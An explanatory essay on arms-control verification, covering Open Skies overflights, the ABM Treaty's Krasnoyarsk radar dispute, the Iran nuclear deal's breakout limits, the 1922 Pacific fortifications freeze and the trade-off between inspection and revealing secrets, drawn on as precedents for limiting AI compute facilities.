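Chemical and nuclear inspectors both work mainly from lists of places, and both have trouble with places that nobody has listed. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, avoided this problem by doing without lists. Its members did not declare any sites or give up any weapons. Instead, each let the others fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over any part of its territory. As OSCE's *Open Skies* explains, the treaty was meant to make military activity more open, and it set no limit on arsenals or capabilities. (The OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna.)

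US President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed Open Skies flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, when both countries already had spy satellites. The resulting treaty took effect in 2002, after Russia's parliament had spent nine years considering it, and eventually had 34 members, with territory stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok.

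### One flight from start to finish

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) contains the rules Germany would have followed if it had wanted to photograph a new factory in western Russia in 2012.

Germany tells Russia and every other member at least 72 hours before its team arrives. The notice lists the aircraft, the crew, the starting airfield and the rough length of the flight, but not the route. Russia has 24 hours to reply and may insist that the Germans use a Russian aircraft.

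If the Germans bring their own aircraft, Russian officials check on arrival that the covers over the camera windows are still in place, which shows that the crew took no pictures on the way. The officials can then examine the aircraft so thoroughly that Deep Cuts' *Open Skies Treaty* compares the inspection to dismantling it.

Germany must submit its route at least 24 hours before takeoff. Russia has four hours to accept it or propose changes, but it may propose changes only because of the weather, the state of the airfields, or a conflict with the treaty's rules. No change may put any point in Russia out of view. If they can't agree within eight hours, Germany may cancel the flight without having it count against its yearly allowance.

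Russian monitors fly aboard the aircraft. It flies straight from point to point without circling, and it must stay high enough to keep its cameras within the agreed limits. The visit can last up to 96 hours, from arrival to the end of the flight. The crew may not transmit any images from the air. After landing, the two sides seal the film together, and each gets a copy. Any other treaty member can buy one.

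Russia would therefore have at least four days' notice before takeoff, but it might learn the route only one day ahead. In that time it could pause an exercise or drive vehicles into a shed, but it could not hide a factory.

### How much of a country the flights could cover

Each member had a passive quota (the most flights it had to accept in a year) and an active quota (the most it could make). The passive quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Germany and several other large countries, and two for Portugal. A country could not make more flights than it had to accept, or use more than half of another country's passive quota. The United States could therefore fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year. It flew over Russia 12 times in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

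These numbers are small for a country of Russia's size. The treaty originally allowed a flight of up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow, with cameras covering the ground up to 50 kilometres away on each side. Even if the cameras had recorded that entire strip, they would have covered only about 3 percent of Russia.

The real share was probably lower. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) gives the share of Alaska and of Kaliningrad, a small Russian region on the Baltic, that one flight could photograph. If those flights covered their full permitted distance, the figures imply strips about 15 to 30 kilometres wide. At that width, a 5,000-kilometre flight would cover less than 1 percent of Russia, and 12 such flights would cover 5 to 10 percent. A government had the right to photograph any area, but its flights could cover only a small part of the territory,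 so it still needed some idea of where to send its aircraft.

### What the sensors could see

The treaty allows four types of sensor and limits the resolution of each. Resolution here means the smallest gap at which two neighbouring objects show up as separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Detailed pictures in daylight |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same, with a live display |
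| Infrared line scanner | 50 cm | Heat, by day or night |
| Imaging radar | 3 m | Large objects, through cloud and darkness |

At 30-centimetre resolution, an analyst can identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) adds that an analyst can also identify industrial plants, airports, roads and railways, but not sensitive details of things like electronic equipment. In a picture of a factory, an analyst could measure the buildings, count the trucks at a loading dock and see large machinery on the roof, but could not read the label on a crate or tell what was in a storage tank.

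The infrared scanner could have been the most useful sensor for judging latent capacity. An idle plant can look like a working one in an ordinary photograph, but a warm roof or a plume of warm water in an infrared image suggests that something is running. Radar would have let crews take images through the cloud common in northern Europe, although at three-metre resolution a truck would be little more than a blur.

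Members made little use of either sensor. The treaty barred infrared scanners until the end of 2005 unless both sides agreed to their use. As late as 2021, members were using only still and video cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. That autumn Germany was certifying a new Airbus A319, which its armed forces described as the first observation aircraft of its type with an infrared sensor (Fiorenza, 2021). By then the United States had left the treaty and Russia was about to leave.

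### About 1,500 flights

Members made about 1,500 flights between 2002 and October 2019, with around 100 a year in the busiest years. Almost a third of all the flights were over Russia and Belarus. The US State Department says the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, while the Russian Foreign Ministry puts the ratio at about two to one.

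The OPCW publishes a yearly account of its inspections, but nobody publishes one of what Open Skies flights found. The treaty has no inspectorate, and its governing body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, deals with quotas, equipment and disputes about the rules. Each government analyses the pictures for itself, so most of what outsiders know about the pictures' value comes from people who used them.

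According to a former senior official cited in *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020), the United States and its allies photographed Russian railway lines, which helped them judge how much military cargo, including nuclear warheads, the lines could carry. The official's other examples were photographs of Russia's nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and previews of places that American inspectors would later visit under nuclear treaties. The railway photographs come closest to a study of latent capacity, because a railway is lawful and mostly carries civilian goods, but its sidings and bridges affect how fast an army can move.

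The best-known use of the treaty came in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine invited other members to fly over its territory to help monitor the border with Russia. Some members also flew over the Russian side, although American officials confirmed in April that Russia had cancelled one US flight, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

The Russian Foreign Ministry says that 19 flights that summer "convincingly proved" there was no build-up of Russian forces near Ukraine. Russia had an interest in that conclusion, and the flights could show only what was visible along their routes on those days, after the host had received notice. The flights also soon stopped. In June 2015 a senior American official, Rose Gottemoeller, said that the United States had been unable to fly near the border on either side since a civilian airliner was shot down there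 in July 2014 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties Closing Skies*). Unarmed aircraft that fly low and fairly slowly are poorly suited to a war zone, so the flights became impossible when other governments most wanted them.

In December 2018, the United States made a special flight over Ukraine at Ukraine's request. Washington said the flight was meant to show its commitment to Ukraine's defence, and observers thought the aircraft probably stayed well away from the contested areas. The flight seems to have been more useful as a political signal than as a source of photographs.

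### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

The longest disputes were about access. Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania, apart from the rest of Russia, and has many military bases. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres. The Russian Foreign Ministry says some earlier crews flew about 1,600 kilometres back and forth over the region, disrupting its only international airport.

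The United States and other members considered the limit a violation. Russia argues that the treaty allowed it and that a crew could still reach any point in Kaliningrad. By its figures, one flight could photograph 77 to 98 percent of the region. If those figures are right, observers lost little coverage. But a host that can shorten flights over one sensitive region has a precedent for shortening them elsewhere.

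The United States did much the same in 2017, when it announced limits on flights over Hawaii, home of its Pacific Fleet. It also stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases, and Russia responded by closing some of its airfields to American flights. In February 2020 Russia allowed American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. By then the Trump administration was close to leaving the treaty, and a senior State Department official said the flight didn't change the basic problem.

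The other dispute grew out of Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a non-member, and from 2010 Russia used this rule to keep observers away from its borders with the two regions. Most other members rejected this reading because they regard both regions as part of Georgia, which is a member of the treaty. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory.

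Russia estimated that the closed strip made up 0.02 percent of its territory. Yet the dispute over it stopped all regular flights in 2018, because the members divide the flight quotas by consensus and could not agree (Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

In a third case, in September 2019, Russia canceled the part of an American and Canadian flight that would have passed over a large military exercise. It said the airspace was too crowded to be safe and offered other dates, which the observers declined. The safety concern may have been real, but photographs taken after the exercise would have been much less useful. Governments could often photograph a missed building later, because it would still be there.

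### The charge that Russia was choosing targets

When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, he cited these restrictions. He also said that Russia appeared to be using pictures from its flights to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, said that Russia had collected intelligence on civilian infrastructure for years (Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*).

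Russia replied that the United States itself had insisted on opening each member's whole territory, and that American crews over Russia filmed more than "parks and beaches". A US official, Christopher Ford, accepted that the alleged targeting was "not a violation per se", but he thought it eroded trust. He declined to give details of the evidence.

The charge is plausible, because a clear picture of a power station is as useful for planning an attack as for reassurance. It is less clear how much the flights added to what Russia already knew. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights had only "incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources.

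Critics saw a contradiction in calling the flights both obsolete and dangerous. Both could be true, because pictures that added nothing for the United States might still have helped Russia, whose satellites some American officials considered weaker. But Russia could also buy commercial satellite pictures sharper than any the treaty allowed, so the flights seem to have contributed only modestly to targeting.

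### Two withdrawals

The American withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020. Every member's right to copies of the images, one of the treaty's main attractions, then became a problem for Russia. It could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their images to Washington. Russia demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not share the images with Washington and would let Russia fly over American bases on their territory.

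On December 30, 2020, sixteen European members rejected Russia's deadline for accepting these terms but offered to keep talking. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not return, and Russia left on December 18, 2021.

The treaty is still in force, but it no longer lets members fly over Russia, the main country most of them wanted to observe. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members, whose representatives meet every month in Vienna. Of these, 28 belong to NATO, and NATO members do not fly over one another under the treaty. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus says it still takes part in the commission's meetings, according to Belarus.by, although it neither made nor accepted flights in 2022.

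### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, argued in 2020 that anyone could download commercial satellite pictures in seconds. He was mostly right about picture quality, since the best satellites took sharper images than the treaty allowed. They also passed over far more often and required no 72-hour notice. In 2014 a Pentagon advisory board had already recommended postponing new cameras for the American aircraft because satellite pictures were so easy to get.

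Aircraft could still fly below clouds that block an ordinary satellite camera and follow a railway that a satellite would struggle to photograph in one pass. These technical advantages helped in particular cases, but they would hardly have justified the treaty for a country with a large satellite fleet.

For other members, the main benefit was getting images at all. Most had no spy satellites, and the Baltic states had no suitable aircraft, but they could join another country's flight or buy the images. The Trump administration looked into giving allies more imagery to fill the gap, which suggests it knew allies would miss what the flights provided.

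The flights also produced evidence that the host could not easily dismiss, because its own officials had inspected the cameras, flown on the aircraft and kept a copy of the pictures. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, predicted that governments would dismiss commercial images as "unofficial, doctored, biased", much as Iran dismissed Israel's documents. Pictures from spy satellites take time to share because a government has to remove sensitive details first.

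Two governments can still disagree about what a photograph means even when they accept that it is genuine. The pictures from the Russian border in 2014, for example, did not settle the argument over Russia's intentions. Satellites had largely replaced the flights as a source of pictures for the United States, but no other source provided pictures that both sides had helped to produce.

### Plants, halls and railways from above

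An aerial camera can photograph a site whether or not it meets the threshold for declaration. The hypothetical paint-solvent plant that dropped out of the chemical declarations when it fell idle would still have been visible from the air. However, aerial photographs could not have shown that its reactors were able to make thiodiglycol. They also would not have shown whether Ruritania's workshop was making centrifuge rotors or aircraft parts, unless the firm left them outside.

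Construction is easier to follow. Regular flights could have recorded the foundations, walls and power lines of Iraq's two unfinished enrichment plants long before Iraq had to report them. An analyst can compare pictures from different dates to estimate how fast the work is going and roughly when the building will be ready. But a large industrial hall may suit several purposes, and the equipment that would distinguish them usually arrives after the roof is on. Pictures of an underground site might show the entrance, the access road and the heap of excavated rock, but not the layout or contents of the rooms below.

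Movement is harder to judge. Many trucks at a supposedly idle factory would raise questions, but with four days' warning the owner could keep them away. A quiet factory on the day of the flight is therefore weak evidence that it is idle.

The OSCE suggested in 2012 that the IAEA and the OPCW could ask members to fly over particular places or share existing pictures, but neither arrangement had really been used. The pictures could have pointed IAEA inspectors to undeclared sites, and the inspected state would have found it hard to call the pictures fabricated. Under the Open Skies Treaty alone, a government that spotted an unexplained building could raise it in the treaty's commission or fly over again, but had no right to send anyone inside.

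## Have states ever limited preparations as well as declaring them?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Additional Protocol and the Open Skies Treaty made lawful capacity easier to see, but mostly did not limit how much of it states could have. The main exceptions are the chemical treaty's cap on Schedule 1 chemicals and its rules for old weapons plants. A limit on AI compute preparations would go further, because a state with too many empty underground halls would be breaking the rules even if it had declared them all accurately.

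At least three agreements have limited preparations: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

### Why the ABM Treaty restricted radars

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to stop each other from building a nationwide defense against nuclear missiles. If one country had started building one, the other would probably have built more missiles to overcome it. In a crisis, a partly protected country might also have been tempted to strike first. The treaty deliberately kept both countries vulnerable, as a ban on hardened AI data centers would.

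A missile defence needs interceptors, launchers, and radars to find incoming warheads and guide the interceptors to them. Factories can make interceptors and launchers out of sight. The most capable radars, called phased arrays, steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. They are the size of large buildings and take years to construct, so they were the slowest part of a national defence to build. A country that already had the radars could have added the rest much faster, just as a state with a finished data hall, power and cooling would need only to bring in chips.

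The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted where large radars could be built, because both countries relied on them too much for warning of an attack to ban them outright. Any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. There it could detect incoming missiles, but it could not track warheads over the country's interior, and an enemy could easily destroy it.

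A statement attached to the treaty set a limit of three million for most other phased-array radars, calculated by multiplying a radar's average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. The statement exempted radars for tracking satellites, so a large radar's legality could still depend on its purpose.

The treaty also covered missile-defence equipment that was under construction or in storage. Leaving a launcher idle therefore did not exempt it from the limits, whereas leaving a chemical plant idle can exempt it from some declarations. The two countries agreed not to build mobile systems or launchers that could reload rapidly, either of which would have shortened breakout time.

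### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. It faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal. The US government replied that it looked just like the Soviet Union's new early-warning radars and would fill a gap in their coverage.

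Soviet officials privately knew that Washington was right. In a December note, Katayev (1986), an arms expert on the Communist Party's staff, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a CIA report from the same year that correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had put the radar there to close the gap in its warning system and to save money by building near existing transport links.

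In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to bring members of the US Congress to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The buildings were still empty shells, years from operation. They had ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast, so the radar would have been badly suited to directing a battle against incoming missiles.

Moscow spent the next two years trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. It had already offered to stop construction if the United States abandoned new radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow considered violations. In October 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, but US Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned that there could be no new strategic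 arms agreement while the radar existed.

The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, but Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed a memo in 1987 recommending that Moscow keep pressing for concessions over the radar. Dismantling had begun by late May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

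The radar's location and direction broke the rule, and anyone with a good satellite picture could check both, so the United States did not have to prove what the radar was for. The treaty also had a vaguer ban on providing "a base" for a nationwide defence, and in 1988 the United States charged that Soviet activities as a whole might be preparations for such a defence. This broader charge depended on Soviet intentions, and Shevardnadze's admission did not settle it.

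The timing was less reassuring. The Americans found the radar early enough, more than four years before Gorbachev halted construction, but almost seven years passed between the discovery and the start of dismantling. If the Soviet Union had kept building, it might have finished the radar while the two governments were still arguing. A single radar would not have amounted to a national defence, so the Americans had more time to respond than governments might have if one large AI site broke a limit.

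### No hiding from satellites

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own national technical means, such as satellites. Article XII prohibited either side from interfering with this monitoring, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser, and from deliberately concealing things in a way that impeded it. Covering a half-built radar to hide it from satellites would have been a violation even if the radar itself was legal.

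The second rule exempted each country's existing construction and assembly practices, so a factory that already worked under a roof could keep doing so. Negotiators also set no limit on laboratory research, because they saw no good way to verify one.

A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled ambiguous cases in private. In 1987, for example, the Soviet Union moved parts of dismantled missile-defence radars to the city of Gomel, where it had no right to deploy them. Washington called this a violation. Satellite images could prompt suspicion but not settle the question, so American officials needed an invitation to look at the parts. Moscow gave one, although the treaty did not require it to, and later destroyed the parts.

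### How the Iran deal bought a year

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, together with the European Union, set limits aimed at a particular breakout time, meaning the time Iran would need to make the uranium for one bomb, not to build the weapon. Estimates of Iran's breakout time before the deal ranged from weeks to a couple of months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade.

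This breakout time depends mainly on how much enriched uranium a state already has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges can process it. The deal limited all three (UN Security Council, 2016).

| Item | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
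| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at the Fordow plant | 1,044, none of them enriching uranium | 15 years |

A rough calculation shows how these limits add up to a year. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. (This assumes a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and that 0.3 percent remains in the waste.) Iran's permitted stock already had about 950 units of work in it. If each IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, the remaining work takes

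(5,400 − 950) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.98 years.

The limit on centrifuges would have been much weaker without the limit on uranium. If Iran had kept about 1,240 kilograms of the same gas instead of 300, it could have made enough material for a bomb without any natural uranium. That would have taken only about 1,460 units of enrichment work, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could have done in under four months. Before the deal, Iran had enough of this gas for about half a dozen bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

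The one-year figure also depended on Iran not quickly reinstalling the centrifuges it had removed. The deal put these in storage under constant IAEA monitoring and did not require Iran to destroy them. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, thought Iran might plausibly reinstall all of them within 45 days. With 15,000 IR-1s running, it could then make a bomb's worth in three months or less. On those figures, the whole effort would take at most about four and a half months. Monitoring would have given early warning of the reinstallation but would not have slowed it.

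The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary, and the deal's limits on centrifuges loosened after the first decade. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated from Iran's enrichment plan that breakout time would fall to four months by the thirteenth year.

### An underground hall left standing

Fordow, built inside a mountain, is the kind of hardened site that would worry a rival in a compute agreement. The deal let Iran keep the site, but Iran had to turn it into a research centre and keep nuclear material out for 15 years. Iran also had to clear one of its two wings, removing the centrifuges, pipework, electrical cabling, vacuum pumps and the blocks that held the machines in place. IAEA inspectors could visit daily on request.

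These measures made the hall slower to use again but left the excavation, which would have been hard to replace. Iran therefore did not need to dig a new site once it had abandoned the limits. When inspectors last visited, on June 10, 2025, Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow to as much as 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### Counting rotor tubes

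The Additional Protocol doesn't cover stocks of rotor tubes, but the Iran deal required monitoring them for 20 years, twice as long as it capped operating centrifuges. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows (thin flexible joints that connect tubes into one longer rotor) and report any change. Inspectors could count and number them, including those inside finished centrifuges.

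Iran also had to declare the specialised machines that shape the tubes and bellows, along with their locations, and let the IAEA monitor them continuously. This covered some of the general equipment that the Additional Protocol leaves out. A secret enrichment plant would have needed thousands of rotors, and Iran could not have taken them from its declared stock or made them on its declared machines without a good chance of detection. It could still have tried to import or build other machines in secret.

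From the end of the deal's eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but at first only without rotors, which the machines need to work. Iran could therefore keep its factories running while the new centrifuges remained unusable.

### Twenty-four days for a disputed site

Under the deal, the IAEA could ask Iran about a suspicious undeclared site and, if the answer didn't satisfy it, request access. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to reach an arrangement. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had seven more days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could overrule Iran even if Russia and China objected.

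The Arms Control Association (2021) argues that Iran would have been very unlikely to remove all traces of nuclear material in 24 days. This argument is reasonable for a site that had handled uranium, but 24 days is plenty of time to remove the machines from a rotor workshop. The same delay would be a serious weakness in a search for boxed AI chips.

While the deal was working, American officials regularly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it, but there were still disputes. In 2016, for example, Iran exceeded the limit on heavy water and argued that the figure was only a guideline.

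### What the IAEA lost when monitoring stopped

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed for the deal.

The IAEA says it has permanently lost its "continuity of knowledge" of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made and still has. Inspectors had been keeping a running count, and any period of weak monitoring makes the whole count less reliable. If they returned now, they could count every rotor Iran showed them, but they could not tell whether Iran had made another thousand since 2021 and hidden them.

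By June 2025 Iran's three main enrichment plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges, over three times the number the deal had allowed it to keep installed. The attacks that month damaged or destroyed several workshops for centrifuge parts, but nobody outside Iran knows what was in storage elsewhere. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan is in a tunnel network. Iran may therefore have an underground hall and centrifuges to install in it.

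### The Pacific fortifications freeze of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty directly limited hardening. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific as they were at the time of signing. They promised not to build new bases there, strengthen coastal defences, or add facilities for repairing warships. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Taiwan and several other islands.

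The clause was part of a bargain in which Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States or Britain, and they agreed not to build or expand bases that would have helped them fight near Japan. Hawaii and Singapore were outside the restricted area, so the Americans and British could still build there.

The treaty did not provide for inspections or list the existing guns, docks and walls. Governments had to rely on diplomats, travellers and spies to notice changes. The treaty also allowed the customary repair and replacement of worn-out equipment, which made small improvements hard to distinguish from maintenance. A large new dockyard would have been hard to hide in a busy port but much easier to hide on a remote island closed to foreigners.

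Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

### What made the limits checkable

| Preparation | What made the limit checkable | After a gap in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Large radars | Size, slow construction, and a position visible from space | A new satellite picture shows what is there |
| Installed centrifuges | Machines that inspectors could count at known plants | Inspectors can recount the declared machines |
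| Rotor tubes and bellows | A countable component made on specialised equipment | Inspectors cannot rebuild the count |
| Pacific fortifications | Nothing in the treaty | There was no agreed inventory to return to |

Large, slow projects are the easiest to limit because checking them takes little cooperation. The United States could watch the Krasnoyarsk radar without Soviet permission, and a few months of cloud would hardly have mattered, since the radar would still have been there afterwards. Small components can be just as important to breakout time, but a limit on them works only while inspectors have an unbroken record. After a gap, even a state that wants to show it has complied may struggle to do so.

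Limiting things that take years to build also gives some protection after an agreement ends. The ABM Treaty required only six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave in December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A country without any of the necessary radars would have needed years longer than the notice period to build a national missile defence. Requiring centrifuges to be kept in storage gives much less protection, because a state that leaves the agreement already has the machines.

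## When does inspection reveal more than a state will accept?

The United States could watch the Krasnoyarsk radar from space, but satellites cannot count boxed chips or see inside an underground hall, so inspectors would have to go in. Inspectors who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that state or copy its technology, and governments have rejected many arms control proposals for that reason.

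### Too little transparency, or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections that could prove a state's compliance would also show its rival too much. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement that leaves the balance of power where the race would have left it. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

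In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to give some minimum chance of catching an attempt to arm, or cheating will be worth the risk. Call that chance L. But closer monitoring also reveals weaknesses. Above some level, H, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

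L ≤ H.

Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection, and satellites and spies provide 20 percent. If inspections could raise the chance to 80 percent before they revealed anything dangerous, the two states could settle on a level between 60 and 80. If inspections began to reveal dangerous information at 50 percent, no level would satisfy both states. If satellites alone provided 60 percent, the states wouldn't need inspectors.

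A state that can break out quickly needs closer monitoring, which raises L. Yet in the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however short the breakout time. This result assumes that a fully cooperative state can make detection almost certain, which is reasonable for a few large plants but much less so for chips that could be in any warehouse in the country.

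Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

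Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's fears, but they don't establish that conclusion, because proof of disarmament might not have satisfied a government that was already trying to remove him. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost, as evidence that thorough inspection was affordable. But the group searched after the invasion, when there was no Iraqi government to refuse.

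### Can outsiders tell the uses apart?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, based on how the equipment looks, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast it could be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about the rest of the military and economy when the technology is highly integrated.

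"Dual Use Deception" predicts that agreements will be hardest to reach in the "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in both sectors. Anti-satellite weapons are an example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that the Reagan administration considered inspecting them too risky. Three rounds of talks failed. Of the five technologies the paper places in the dead zone, only biotechnology is covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no real means of verification.

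Chemical plants and centrifuges fall outside the dead zone in their scheme. The row for data centers is based on the same tests and on their forecast that AI will spread through both armed forces and the economy.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Poorly, because the same reactors can make pesticide or weapons ingredients | Low, because only specialised units handle chemical weapons | High, because much of industry uses chemicals |
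| Centrifuge plants | Poorly, because the same machines can enrich reactor fuel or bomb material | Low, because nuclear weapons have a narrow role | Low, because the main use is electricity |
| AI data centers | Poorly, because the same chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons programme | High and probably rising | High, because banks, hospitals and offices share them |

States accepted intrusive inspection of centrifuge plants partly because an inspector there learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy. In the chemical weapons talks, companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. Inspecting a data center could reveal both trade secrets and information about the wider armed forces or economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

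Their forecast concerns what AI systems do, whereas a ban on hardening concerns where the chips are and what protects them. Tunnel entrances and thick roofs are much easier to recognise than the purpose of a computation, so such a ban is closer to the limits on warships, because states could tell warships from merchant ships even though shipping was everywhere. For such technologies, states have mostly relied on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections. Boxed chips remain in the dead zone, since a crate of them looks the same whether the buyer plans to use them in a hospital system or a bunker.

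The data set is only an indirect guide to chips because it covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, and leaves out components such as microprocessors. The authors say that most of the excluded technologies would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no agreement limits them. However, they think agreements are lacking partly because states had little to gain from restraint.

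The two papers, which share an author, give different explanations for how the superpowers limited long-range missiles without inspections in the 1970s after failing to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue instead that the rockets had become easier to tell apart, because space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites, while the military had moved its missiles into silos. Both explanations may be right, because satellites help only if there is a visible difference to photograph. For a compute agreement, the second explanation suggests writing rules that make permitted sites look different from forbidden ones.

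### Managed access

When inspectors have to go in, managed access lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the suspected violation. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of searching them all. It may also limit chemical tests to showing whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.

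The host may hide things from inspectors, but in return it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that they are unrelated to the suspicion. It can offer this alternative proof by, for example, lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose inspectors come to a military depot that stores secret radar equipment. Another state suspects that the depot also contains a nerve agent precursor. There are 20 storerooms, and the host agrees that the team may pick any eight. If the precursor is in one room, the team has a 40 percent chance of picking it. If it is spread over four rooms, the chance of picking at least one of them is

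1 − C(16, 8)/C(20, 8) ≈ 90 percent.

In one room the inspectors find a covered object the size of a van. The host folds back a corner of the cover to show cables and circuit boards. This rules out a van-sized chemical tank, but a few drums could still be hidden behind the electronics, so the team wipes nearby surfaces and tests the wipes. The instrument reports only listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so the test doesn't reveal what the radar under the cover is made of. The host still has to offer some proof for the 12 rooms the team didn't pick, such as a look from each doorway.

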